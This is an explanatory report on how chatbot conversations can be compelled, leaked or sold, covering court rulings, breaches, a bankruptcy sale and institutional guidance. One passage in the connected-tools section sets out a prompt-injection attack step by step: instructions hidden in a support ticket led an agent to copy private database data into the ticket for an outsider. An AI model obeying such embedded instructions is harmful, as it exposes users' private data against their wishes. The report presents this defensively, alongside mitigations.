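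Rakoff gave the provider's terms the most weight, but his description of them is incomplete. Citing Anthropic's February 2025 policy, he wrote that the company used chats to train Claude. At the time, Anthropic did not yet train on consumers' chats by default, and the opinion doesn't mention whether Heppner had allowed training. Rakoff's point about disclosure is sounder, because Anthropic had reserved the right to disclose personal data in disputes and litigation, whether or not a user had opted out of training.

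Dominguez Braswell accepted that providers collect chats for training, but held that this doesn't end all expectation of privacy. She noted that Google can technically reach millions of people's emails, yet nobody concludes that Gmail users have given up confidentiality. She thought chatbot users might have an even stronger case for privacy because companies design chatbots to draw people out, and she cited the finding by King and colleagues that the conversational format encourages disclosure. A defender of Heppner could answer that an email service only carries a message to someone else, while a chatbot replies to it. An essay published by the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, a group of lawyers in upstate New York, defends the ruling by arguing that generative AI functions as a conversational partner.

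Training and contracts mattered much more to judges when one side wanted to upload the other side's confidential files. Dominguez Braswell barred this unless a contract forbids the provider to train on the files, forbids it to disclose them beyond what the service needs, and lets the user delete them. The party must also keep written proof of those terms. She acknowledged that this rules out most free and cheap chatbots and hurts people who can't afford a business account. A personal ChatGPT account with training turned off would probably not qualify, since OpenAI may still train on a conversation that the user rates. A Kansas judge barred the parties in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* from putting any evidence they had exchanged into open AI tools, partly because nobody can remove data from a trained model.

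None of the opinions in Heppner, Warner, Morgan or Assini turns on a user's own training setting.

The UK's Upper Tribunal went further than Rakoff in *Munir*, a November 2025 decision listed in the researcher Damien Charlotin's database of rulings. The judges observed that a lawyer who puts a client's letters into an "open source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. They considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot safe. This misdescribes the technology. ChatGPT isn't open source, a chat doesn't appear on the internet unless someone shares it, and Microsoft trains on consumers' Copilot chats by default in most countries. But the judges drew the same line between consumer and business tools as the American orders on confidential files, and an English lawyer would be unwise to ignore their remark.

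### Demanding chats from the provider

In the United States, the rules for getting chats from a provider depend on whether the Stored Communications Act applies. Congress passed it in 1986, with email and rented computer storage in mind. It forbids companies that carry or store people's communications to disclose the contents, with listed exceptions, and a subpoena in a private lawsuit is not among them. If the Act covers chatbots, a provider's obligations look like this:

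| Demand | Who issues it | What the provider must give |
|---|---|---|
| Civil subpoena | A lawyer for one side | Account records, but not the text of chats |
| Prosecutor's subpoena | A prosecutor or grand jury | Name, address, payment details, login times |
| Court order | A judge, on specific facts | Other metadata |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | The text of chats as well |

For warrants, the last row reflects practice since 2010, when a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that people can reasonably expect their stored emails to be private.

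It isn't clear that the Act covers chatbots. In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge killings, OpenAI relied partly on the Act to argue that the killer's chat logs should stay secret. On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that the company had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered the logs released on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives. Her ruling concerned secrecy in one case, and OpenAI might argue the point better in another. But if other judges agree with her, the Act will not stop parties to a lawsuit from subpoenaing chats directly from the provider.

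The training setting could matter because the part of the Act that best fits a chatbot protects stored text only if the customer hasn't authorized the provider to read it for purposes other than storage and processing. A lawyer could argue that a user who allows training has given that permission. A user who has opted out would have a stronger reply, though not as strong as a ZDR customer's, because OpenAI still checks consumers' chats for abuse. No court appears to have decided this question.

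Two people in a dispute over a New York lending company subpoenaed OpenAI for the chats of John Recchio, a defendant who was representing himself. They wanted any prompts, uploads and answers that mentioned them, their company or the case. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, blocked the subpoena on June 4 and warned Recchio that his own use of AI was frustrating the lawsuit. She relied on Morgan and treated the chats as preparation for litigation, without discussing the Act. Her reasoning would not protect someone whose chats had nothing to do with preparing a case.

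Prosecutors have also subpoenaed OpenAI. In June 2026, defense lawyers in a Manhattan criminal case asked the judge to cancel one such subpoena, according to the court-reporting site Inner City Press (2026). They objected that it was too broad, had the wrong dates and would reveal their conversations with the defendant.

Recchio could fight the subpoena because he knew about it. Under federal rules, lawyers must notify the other parties before they send a subpoena for documents, but they don't have to notify a user who isn't a party. If the patient's lawyers subpoenaed OpenAI for the administrator's chats, the hospital would be notified, but the administrator would have to rely on the hospital or OpenAI to tell her. Under the Act, investigators with a warrant don't have to tell the user, and a judge can forbid the provider from telling them.

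Providers' transparency reports cover only some of the ways others obtain a user's chats. The 28 emergency requests that OpenAI lists for the first half of 2026 are a special category. Counts of government requests leave out requests from private opponents, such as the people who sought Recchio's account. They also leave out chats that agents take from someone's home, so Heppner's 31 records would not appear in Anthropic's figures.

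### Deleting chats once a lawsuit is likely

Users, like providers, have a duty to keep evidence, including their chats. The duty begins when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable, which may be well before anyone files one. Until then, people may generally delete what they like.

Suppose the patient's lawyer writes to the hospital on December 10, and on December 15 the administrator deletes her own chat and can't recover it. Under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a judge first asks whether the hospital took reasonable steps to keep the chat and whether the information exists elsewhere. The incident report is still in the hospital's records, but the administrator's follow-up questions, which may have included whether the ward could have prevented the error, probably aren't saved anywhere else. If the loss harms the patient's case, the judge can order measures to repair the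 harm. If the judge finds that someone deleted the chat in order to deprive the patient of it, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the chat was unfavorable to the hospital, and in extreme cases the hospital can lose the lawsuit.

Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

Temporary chats are harder to judge. Nobody has a general duty to create records, and the administrator could have discussed the error with a colleague by telephone without leaving any. But a temporary chat creates a written record, which the provider then erases. The closest precedent is the antitrust litigation over Google's Play Store, in which a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve evidence because it let employees leave the history of their internal chats off, so the messages were deleted after a day. The judge told the jury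 it could infer that the lost messages were unfavorable to Google. No published ruling appears to have penalized anyone for a temporary conversation with a chatbot, but a hospital whose staff switched to temporary chats the week the lawyer's letter arrived would be in much the same position as Google.

Automatic deletion raises the same problem. If a hospital's workspace erases chats after three months, someone has to suspend the rule for staff involved in a dispute. National Law Review advises that litigation holds, the notices telling employees what to keep, must now cover AI use. A short retention period is much easier to defend if the hospital set it long before any dispute rather than afterwards.

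### The case for an AI privilege

In June 2025, shortly after the order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed something like an "AI privilege". He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Unlike a provider's settings, a privilege would protect every copy of a chat, including one on the user's own laptop.

The case for protecting chats from use in court is that people already confide in chatbots as they would in a lawyer or therapist. Someone who can't afford either types the same secrets into ChatGPT that a richer person would tell a professional, but only the richer person's secrets are protected in court. If users think a court may read their chats, some will leave out facts that a useful answer depends on.

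Rakoff cites the main objection, from Ira Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), that every privilege courts recognize depends on "a trusting human relationship". A lawyer owes duties to the client and can lose their license for betraying them, whereas a chatbot provider has no such license. OpenAI and Anthropic also have staff who can read flagged chats and report users to the police, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise of lawyer-like secrecy. Courts interpret even existing privileges narrowly, because a privilege keeps relevant evidence from the judge and jury.

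The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits raise a more practical difficulty. Corley described ChatGPT's answers to the killer, who had said she was a minor with mental health problems, as a central issue. Attorney-client privilege survives the client's death, so a similar privilege for chatbots might have kept those answers from the victims' families and protected OpenAI. Lawmakers could avoid this with an exception for lawsuits against the provider and, as attorney-client privilege already has, an exception for people who seek help with a crime. This narrower privilege would still cover a user who had asked about a divorce or an illness.

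Most of the 2026 civil rulings already give people preparing their own lawsuits much of what Altman wants. The gap is larger for health and personal matters, because chats lack the protection that federal courts give to conversations with a licensed psychotherapist. Congress could narrow that gap without creating a privilege by stating that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Investigators would then need a warrant to get the text of chats from a provider, and opponents in civil suits would have to request it from the user. This would not have helped Heppner, because the FBI had a warrant and took the records from his home.

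## Breaches, shared links, connected services and company sales

A conversation can reach strangers even if the provider keeps its promise not to train on it. A thief may copy the provider's database, a user may accidentally publish a chat, another company's app may keep its own copy, or the provider may go bankrupt and sell its records. The training opt-out doesn't directly prevent any of this, because none of it involves a trained model. The other controls help in some cases.

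| How the conversation gets out | Would deleting the chat have helped? | Would zero data retention (ZDR) have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine lists a chat that the user shared | Only before someone copies the page | Not offered for personal accounts |
| Outsiders get into the provider's storage | Yes, once the provider has erased its copy | Yes, except for files and other data that features save |
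| Someone signs in with a stolen password | Yes, at once | Not offered for personal accounts |
| A contractor loses account details | No | No |
| A browser extension copies the page | No | No |
| A reseller or connected tool keeps a copy | Only for the provider's copy | Only for the provider's copy |
| An eavesdropper studies encrypted traffic | No | No |
| The provider sells its records | Yes, once the provider has erased its copy | Yes, with the same exception |

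### Shared links

ChatGPT users can share a chat through a link, and anyone who has the link can read it. In 2025 OpenAI also offered a checkbox that made a shared chat "discoverable", which allowed search engines to list it. That July the magazine *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 shared chats in Google's results, some of them about users' health and relationships. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash, as King and colleagues note.

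The Grok leak was much larger. More than 370,000 conversations became publicly searchable because users pressed a share button, according to Mireshghallah and Li. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posted shared Nova chats for search engines to index, with the user's name removed.

Neither company was broken into, and OpenAI's users had ticked a box. But many people share a link so that one colleague can read a conversation, and may not realize that they are publishing a web page. If the hospital administrator sends the ward manager a link to her summary, the page also contains the incident report she pasted in above it. Copying the summary into an email would have shared only the summary. Deleting the link removes the page, but not copies that other people have made.

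### Open databases and stolen passwords

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open and control. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat history and secret keys. In July 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported a flaw in Meta AI that had let users see other people's private prompts and the answers. Both cases are known because researchers reported them. A thief would have had no reason to, so such exposures probably happen more often than is publicly known.

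Thieves can also sign in as the user. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 225,000 OpenAI logins offered on dark web markets, hidden sites where criminals trade stolen data. A thief with the administrator's password can see the same chats she can, so deleting a chat hides it from the thief immediately, even before OpenAI erases its own copy.

Some breaches expose only metadata. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyze traffic on its developer website. OpenAI told its API customers that the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no prompts, answers, passwords or payment details. It then stopped using Mixpanel. ZDR would not have helped, since these were account records. But an attacker who knows which developer at a hospital's software vendor uses OpenAI can send that person a convincing fake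 warning about an expired key. If the developer falls for it, the attacker may be able to use the key to open files the vendor has stored with OpenAI.

The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic had a similar reach. The security startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into the company's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached any conversations with Claude. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты стороннего стартапа взломали Anthropic* (Монахова) also says this.

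That assurance comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in giving it, but it is plausible. Companies commonly keep business software separate from the systems that store customers' chats, and Cathedral would have had good reason to publicize any access to chats. The intrusion still shows that a provider's security depends partly on the software it buys from others.

### What a thief gets in one day

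Retention largely determines how much a thief can take. For someone who uses a chatbot at a constant rate,

chats in storage = chats per day × days the provider keeps each one

Suppose two people each start four chats a day. One deletes every chat the same evening, and the provider erases it 30 days later. The other's provider keeps each chat for five years. If a thief copies everything on one day, the thief gets

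4 × 30 = 120 chats from the first person

4 × 1,825 = 7,300 chats from the second

The second person loses about 61 times as many chats. If one chat in ten names a patient, the first person loses 12 of those chats and the second loses 730.

The full gap takes five years to build up. After one year of use, the second person has 1,460 chats in storage, about 12 times as many as the first. Anthropic's five-year period for users who allow training dates only from autumn 2025, so no Claude user has anywhere near five years of chats stored under it yet. Anthropic also detaches those chats from the user's ID, which would make it harder for a thief to tell whose they are. Turning off training at Anthropic still has the side benefit of avoiding the five-year copy.

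The gap also narrows the longer a thief has access, because short retention protects old chats much better than current ones. Over 90 days, the thief could collect the chats already stored plus every new one, or 480 from the first person and 7,660 from the second, about 16 times as many.

The same reasoning applies to a single chat, such as the one about the medication error. Suppose that thieves copy a provider's storage at random times, on average once every ten years. The chance that this happens while the provider still holds the chat is

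1 − e^(−years kept ÷ 10)

which is about 0.8% for 30 days and 39% for five years. The rate of one theft in ten years is invented, and nobody has enough data on chatbot providers to estimate the true one.

The 30-day limits apply only to deleted and temporary chats. If someone opts out of training but never deletes her chats, OpenAI and Anthropic set no limit on how long they store them. At four chats a day, she would have 14,600 in storage after ten years.

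### Apps, resellers and extensions

Many people use language models through another company, such as OmniGPT, which sold access to several providers' chatbots through one website. Mireshghallah and Li report that a breach of OmniGPT in February 2025 compromised more than 34 million messages and 30,000 accounts. Even if OpenAI had immediately deleted its own copies of the messages, that would not have protected the copies OmniGPT held.

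The developer of such an app may also make privacy choices on its users' behalf. OpenAI doesn't train on API traffic by default, but Mireshghallah and Li note that it has offered developers free daily usage in exchange for sharing their traffic. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, has offered free models that log every prompt and answer. Opting out of training in a personal ChatGPT account doesn't apply to an app built on either arrangement. The app's users may not know which model it uses, let alone what its developer agreed to.

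Browser extensions can collect chats without going through the provider. An extension with permission to read the page can read a prompt before the browser encrypts it and the answer after the browser decrypts it. Mireshghallah and Li say that two popular extensions, ChatGPT Writer and Merlin, collect extensive data despite their privacy claims. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, an extension people install to protect their privacy, had been capturing conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots since July. Urban VPN Proxy and related extensions from the same publisher had more than 8 million users in total.

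Neither a temporary chat nor a business account would have protected those users from the copying. The hospital's IT department could have prevented it by controlling which extensions staff could install.

### Connected tools

ChatGPT and Claude can connect to services such as email, calendars and document stores. Each connection can create copies of data, because the provider receives the documents that the model reads and the connected service receives whatever the model sends it. The connected service's own terms cover what it receives, including from customers with ZDR. Mireshghallah and Li found that users often have to delete imported data by hand in several places to remove it completely.

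Connections also let outsiders give the model instructions. The model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as a single stream of text, so it may follow a command that someone has hidden in a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Mireshghallah and Li describe an attack published in 2025 on Supabase, a database service:

1. An outsider wrote a support ticket that included instructions for an AI agent.
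2. A developer's agent, which had full access to the company's database, read the ticket.
3. The agent followed the instructions, copied private data from the database and wrote it into the ticket.
4. The outsider opened the ticket and read the data.

All the software did what its designers had allowed, and nobody stole a password. Mireshghallah and Li cite Willison's explanation that such attacks need an agent that can read private data, read text from untrusted people, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack. For instance, a hospital that lets an agent search patient records could block it from opening outside email. That works better than having staff monitor the agent, since Mireshghallah and Li report that human oversight has been largely ineffective at catching privacy harms.

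The usual controls do little to stop an agent from posting a connected database somewhere else. Deleting the chat afterwards doesn't bring the data back, and the agent may leak the data even if the provider stores nothing.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper on a hospital's wireless network who intercepts only encrypted data can still learn something from it. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces, a few letters or words at a time, as the model produces it. Encryption hides the letters in each piece but not its approximate length, so the eavesdropper sees a series of sizes and the pauses between them. An answer about morphine, with its long drug names and numbers, produces a different pattern from an answer about holiday plans.

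To exploit this, the eavesdropper asks the chatbot many questions on one topic and many unrelated ones, records the traffic, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier can then sort other people's traffic the same way without decrypting it.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this method on 28 models from major providers, using questions about money laundering as the target. For many models, the classifier separated the target from other topics almost perfectly. They estimated that even if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target, the classifier could still identify 5% to 20% of the target conversations for many models, with no false alarms.

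That result would be useful to a government or an internet provider looking for people who ask about one forbidden subject. It is less useful against the administrator, because the classifier can only detect a topic chosen in advance and can't recover the patient's name or any other word of the report.

After the researchers warned the providers, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of an answer, so that its size reveals less about its contents. Mistral, a French AI company, made a similar change. McDonald and Bar Or tested this defense and two others, sending several words at once and inserting dummy packets, and found that each weakened the attack but did not fully stop it. Users have no account setting that helps. A developer can have the API return the whole answer at once, which hides most of the pattern but makes the user wait.

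### When the company itself is for sale

Character.AI, which runs a service where people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It asked the court to let it sell substantially all its assets, including its users' chats.

On November 14, Character.AI chose a first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in Delaware the day before. The signed contract set the price at $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the deal depended on a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises to the buyer about users' privacy consents would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy after that. Hong (2026),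 in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, also found no privacy limits on the buyer.

On November 23, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats included sexual conversations and talks with "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and network address, and to risk scores for users the company had flagged. The buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and it could pass the data on to a new owner without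 telling anyone.

The officials also quoted the company's privacy policy, which said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Under US bankruptcy law, a judge can still approve a sale that conflicts with the seller's privacy policy after the court has appointed an independent privacy ombudsman, provided nobody shows that the sale would break another law. Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe*, on behalf of Oregon's justice department, that the state's attorney general had secured a court-appointed monitor to review this sale. The attorneys general argued that the sale would break other laws, including the federal rule against sharing the data of children under 13 without a parent's permission.

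The auction still went ahead. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on November 24, after Character.AI disclosed that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was backing the bidder, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). At the December 1 auction, Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won a license to some of the technology and certain legal claims for $20 million.

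In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that chats will move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, characters and histories, but that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer.

The company's distinction is partly reasonable. Users who want to keep talking to the same characters need the new owner to have their chats, while they don't need an advertiser to have them. But the states' main complaint was about what the new owner may do later, and the buyer's commitment to "high safety and privacy standards" comes from a press release. The states got much of what they wanted for children, though only for accounts that the company recognizes as belonging to minors. A 15-year-old who signed up as an adult might have their chats transferred along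 with the adults'. The company did not explain what will happen to the minors' chats that it excludes from the sale.

As of December 5, the court has not approved the deal. It will hear arguments on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close the sale around December 31. The judge could attach conditions, such as requiring the buyer to honor deletion requests.

The training opt-out would not have kept anyone's chats out of the sale. The issue is not limited to struggling companies, since OpenAI's privacy policy allows the same kind of transfer. A Character.AI user who wants to keep her chats from the new owner would have to delete them before the sale closes and rely on a bankrupt company to erase its copies in time.

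## What hospitals, law firms and public bodies can assume

A hospital, law firm or government office has to decide in advance where its staff may type confidential text. The table compares five arrangements under the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in late 2026. The last is self-hosting, in which an institution runs an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) on its own computers.

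Unlike a contractual promise, a technical guarantee holds even if the provider does not keep its commitments. "No protection" means the arrangement does nothing to prevent the harm.

| Arrangement | Training leakage | Provider staff reading | Compelled disclosure | Breach | Change of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account, training off | Contractual promise, with exceptions | No protection for flagged chats | No protection | No protection | No protection |
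| Business workspace | Contractual promise | Contractual promise, with exceptions | No protection for saved chats | Contractual promise | Contractual promise, if the contract fixes the terms |
| API with default logging | Contractual promise | Contractual promise, except for flagged requests | No protection for stored logs | Contractual promise | Contractual promise, if the contract fixes the terms |
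| API with zero data retention (ZDR) | Contractual promise | Contractual promise, except for flagged images | Contractual promise | Contractual promise | No protection |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Technical guarantee | Technical guarantee | No protection | No protection | Technical guarantee |

No arrangement that sends text to a provider has a technical guarantee in any column. ZDR comes closest, because a court or a thief can't get text that the provider has erased, but only the provider knows whether it did so. In the breach column, a promise means that the provider commits to security measures and to reporting incidents, since nobody can promise that a breach won't happen.

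An institution that self-hosts a model keeps its own logs, so a judge can order it to produce them, and its servers may be easier to break into than OpenAI's. But the demand goes to the institution, whose lawyers can contest it, and its records can't be drawn into a lawsuit between a newspaper and an AI company.

An institution can reasonably assume that a large provider won't train on the institution's business data, because the provider would risk a lot for little gain. It should also assume that any stored copy can be disclosed in a lawsuit, and that the terms for the newest models may change within a budget year.

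### Staff outside the contract

The table applies to the account an employee uses, which may not be the one the institution paid for. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, including uploading company information to free public tools.

The security company Netskope reported the same year that 71% of healthcare workers still used personal AI accounts for work, down from 87% a year earlier. Netskope sells products that control this behavior, and its customers aren't a random sample of hospitals, but it measured their network traffic instead of relying on what workers reported. The fall suggests that staff move to approved tools when they have them.

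Law firms have a similar gap between use and preparation. In an article for the District of Columbia's bar, written on behalf of the legal software company 8am, Heidrick reports that 58% of firms with more than 20 lawyers have adopted AI, while 19% of firms call themselves "very prepared" for the changes it will bring.

In December 2025 the Dutch city of Eindhoven disclosed that its staff had uploaded files containing residents' personal data to public AI websites. It blocked those sites and directed staff to a version of Microsoft Copilot inside its own environment. Large customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can also configure their networks so that only accounts from their own workspace can sign in. Neither of these network controls stops a nurse from using a public chatbot on their own phone.

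If an approved tool is worse than the free one, some staff will use the free one instead. This is a practical argument against the strictest policies, because a hospital that permits only a slow, outdated model may end up with more patient records in personal accounts than one with a decent contract.

### Health privacy agreements

A personal ChatGPT account doesn't come with the business associate agreement that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires, so pasting in an incident report with patient information is probably an unauthorized disclosure even with training turned off.

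The scope of OpenAI's business associate agreements has changed. A November 2024 version covered API use only if the customer had zero data retention (ZDR) and used features eligible for it. By November 2026, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* listed file storage, vector stores and batch jobs, all of which keep data. A hospital can therefore no longer take a signed agreement as evidence that OpenAI's API stores nothing, which was a roughly correct assumption in 2024.

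OpenAI also covers several ChatGPT products, including ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians. It excludes some of their features, such as tasks that run automatically when something happens in a connected app, and warns customers not to assume that an unlisted feature is covered. The API addresses for agents and saved conversations are not on the list. OpenAI says patient information should not be included in support requests or screenshots.

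The agreement controls what the provider may do with patient information and how it must respond to unauthorized uses and security incidents. In the 2024 version, OpenAI promises to report these promptly, to hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and to give the US health department access to its HIPAA records. After discovering a breach, the hospital has at most 60 days to notify patients.

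Two clauses put more of the burden on the hospital than its staff may expect. HIPAA generally limits disclosures to the minimum necessary for the purpose, and the hospital agrees that everything it sends meets that test. If the administrator includes the patient's name in a report she only wants summarized, that is the hospital's mistake, not OpenAI's. OpenAI also caps its total liability at $1 million or three times the customer's payments over the previous year, whichever is greater. For a hospital that pays $200,000 a year, the cap would be $1 million, or $10 per patient if a breach exposed 100,000 patients. That might not pay for the notification letters and telephone lines.

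Coverage under Anthropic's agreement depends on details that few clinicians would notice. According to Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers*, a standard Enterprise plan has no coverage until its primary owner turns on HIPAA compliance and accepts the agreement. After that, Claude Code can be covered when a hospital programmer runs it in a terminal, but not when it is opened through an extension in a popular code editor, although both versions work. Connectors to Gmail and Google Drive aren't covered even after an administrator enables them.

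Some settings give stronger protection than a promise. Anthropic removes ratings, bug reports and session-sharing links from Claude Code and its desktop agent, Cowork, when a hospital applies the HIPAA configuration to them. Staff then can't release a conversation by clicking thumbs down, which is the most likely way around an ordinary training opt-out.

Providers may still store data. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, hospitals can use its most capable models with patient information in several products, but those models normally come with 30-day retention. US health privacy law allows this retention, and a hospital that wants no stored copy has to negotiate for that separately.

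### Lawyers and their clients' secrets

American lawyers work under state rules, mostly based on the American Bar Association's model rules. Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing information about a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the disclosure is implicitly authorized as part of the work, or an exception applies.

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, a lawyer needs informed consent before entering client information into a self-learning generative AI tool, meaning one whose later answers could reveal that information. A standard sentence in an engagement letter isn't enough. The training opt-out can therefore determine whether a lawyer ordinarily has to ask the client.

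How far that goes is in dispute. Leben, in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*, argues that much of the profession has read Opinion 512 too broadly. He is a former Kansas appeals judge who teaches legal ethics. Under the official comment on Rule 1.6, he points out, a lawyer has to make reasonable efforts, judged by five factors:

- how sensitive the information is
- how likely disclosure is without more safeguards
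- what those safeguards cost
- how difficult they are to use
- how much they interfere with representing clients

Opinion 512's version of this list omits cost. Leben gives the example of a lawyer working alone who pays for a consumer service with no-training terms and limited retention, turns off optional sharing, and keeps her most sensitive records out of it. He complains that she can rarely tell from current guidance whether she has done enough.

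The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, has published a stricter worked example. The lawyer in it decides never to put confidential information into a public tool, but accepts business-class and enterprise-grade tools with safeguards. The regulator advises getting informed consent before putting even de-identified information into a public tool. This position is closer to Leben's than it looks, because Leben worries that ethics committees will require contracts only large firms can negotiate, and the Illinois example allows business-class tools, which a small office can usually buy with a credit card.

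Newer guidance mostly adds duties to investigate. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports that Alabama expects lawyers to find out whether a vendor keeps prompts, trains on them, or lets anyone read them. Deploying a tool without basic checks can violate the duty of competence. The New York State Bar Association's governing body approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31, 2026.

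California and Florida have not finalized their proposed guidance on lawyers' use of AI. California's bar has proposed amending six rules, including the one on confidentiality. After public criticism, it revised the proposal in June to raise the threshold for a confidentiality violation (Bloomberg Law, *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback*, 2026). The amendments are not yet in force, and the deadline for objections is January 12, 2027 (State Bar of California, *Public Comment*). Florida's proposed opinion would forbid lawyers to let AI agents take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment (Robert, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, 2026).

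### Public records

A public body can break the law by erasing a conversation. Public-records laws generally apply to documents based on their subject, not where they are stored. In 2017 California's highest court held that messages about public business can be public records even if an official sent them from a personal account. The same reasoning would cover a city planner's conversations with a chatbot when the planner uses a personal account to draft a zoning decision.

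Public records requests for chat histories have already succeeded. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used the UK's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Later that year, journalists in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT records from the cities of Everett and Bellingham.

A city that buys zero data retention (ZDR) may therefore have to keep its own log, and a city that lets staff use temporary chats may be letting them destroy records. A managed workspace is better suited to the duty to keep records. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025) states that Enterprise chats are kept until users delete them unless the workspace owner sets a retention period, which had to be at least 90 days. A city should match that period to its legal schedule for each type of record, which may run for years.

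### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an institution to have a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf, and the contract must limit the company to the institution's instructions. A business workspace or the API can meet this requirement. An employee's personal account can't, because only the employee has agreed to the provider's consumer terms. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that entering patients' data into a chatbot can be a data breach, and cited a case at a doctor's office. The office would normally have to report such a breach within 72 hours.

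Data residency can keep a European customer's text in the region, but it doesn't protect the text from American courts. Since 2018, US law has let investigators with a warrant demand data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities without French approval. OpenAI charges 10% more for data residency on eligible models released since March 5, 2026.

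Removing names may help more in Europe than it used to. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to reverse the codes. The data remains personal for the hospital that holds the key. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the EU's data protection regulation. A hospital that relies on the ruling has to be able to show that the provider couldn't work out who the patient was, which is difficult when the text describes an unusual overdose.

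### Classified and official material

Governments allow classified information only on computer systems they have approved for that level of secrecy. No setting in a commercial account changes this, and an employee may commit a crime just by pasting a classified paragraph into a chat.

Unclassified official material is less clear-cut. Agencies approve particular products, and the US government uses a program called FedRAMP to assess the security of cloud services. OpenAI offers FedRAMP versions of ChatGPT and its API, but the approval doesn't cover the public website. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency, who had special permission to use ChatGPT, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version the previous summer, setting off the agency's automatic warnings. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". If the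 head of that agency can make this mistake, a written policy is unlikely to prevent it among ordinary staff.

### Bans and approved tools

Institutions tended to ban chatbots at first. Samsung banned them on company devices in May 2023 after engineers pasted source code into one. The US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft Copilot in March 2024, then began offering a version with stronger protections in September 2025. Many institutions now approve specific tools for specific kinds of information, as the House did.

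On June 10, 2026, one day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with mandatory 30-day retention, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model. Company lawyers were reviewing the retention terms because of concerns about customer data and confidential information. The reaction was unusual because Microsoft is one of the world's largest software companies. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) presents it as a sign of how quickly AI safety rules can become management problems for businesses.

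The reports rest on unnamed sources, so the exact limits are uncertain. The day before, though, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026) had begun offering the same model to its customers, with a notice that it required data retention. Selling a tool that a company's lawyers haven't cleared for its own staff isn't necessarily hypocritical, since each customer can weigh the terms for itself. But a hospital can't assume that a large company would trust a model with its own secrets just because the company sells it.

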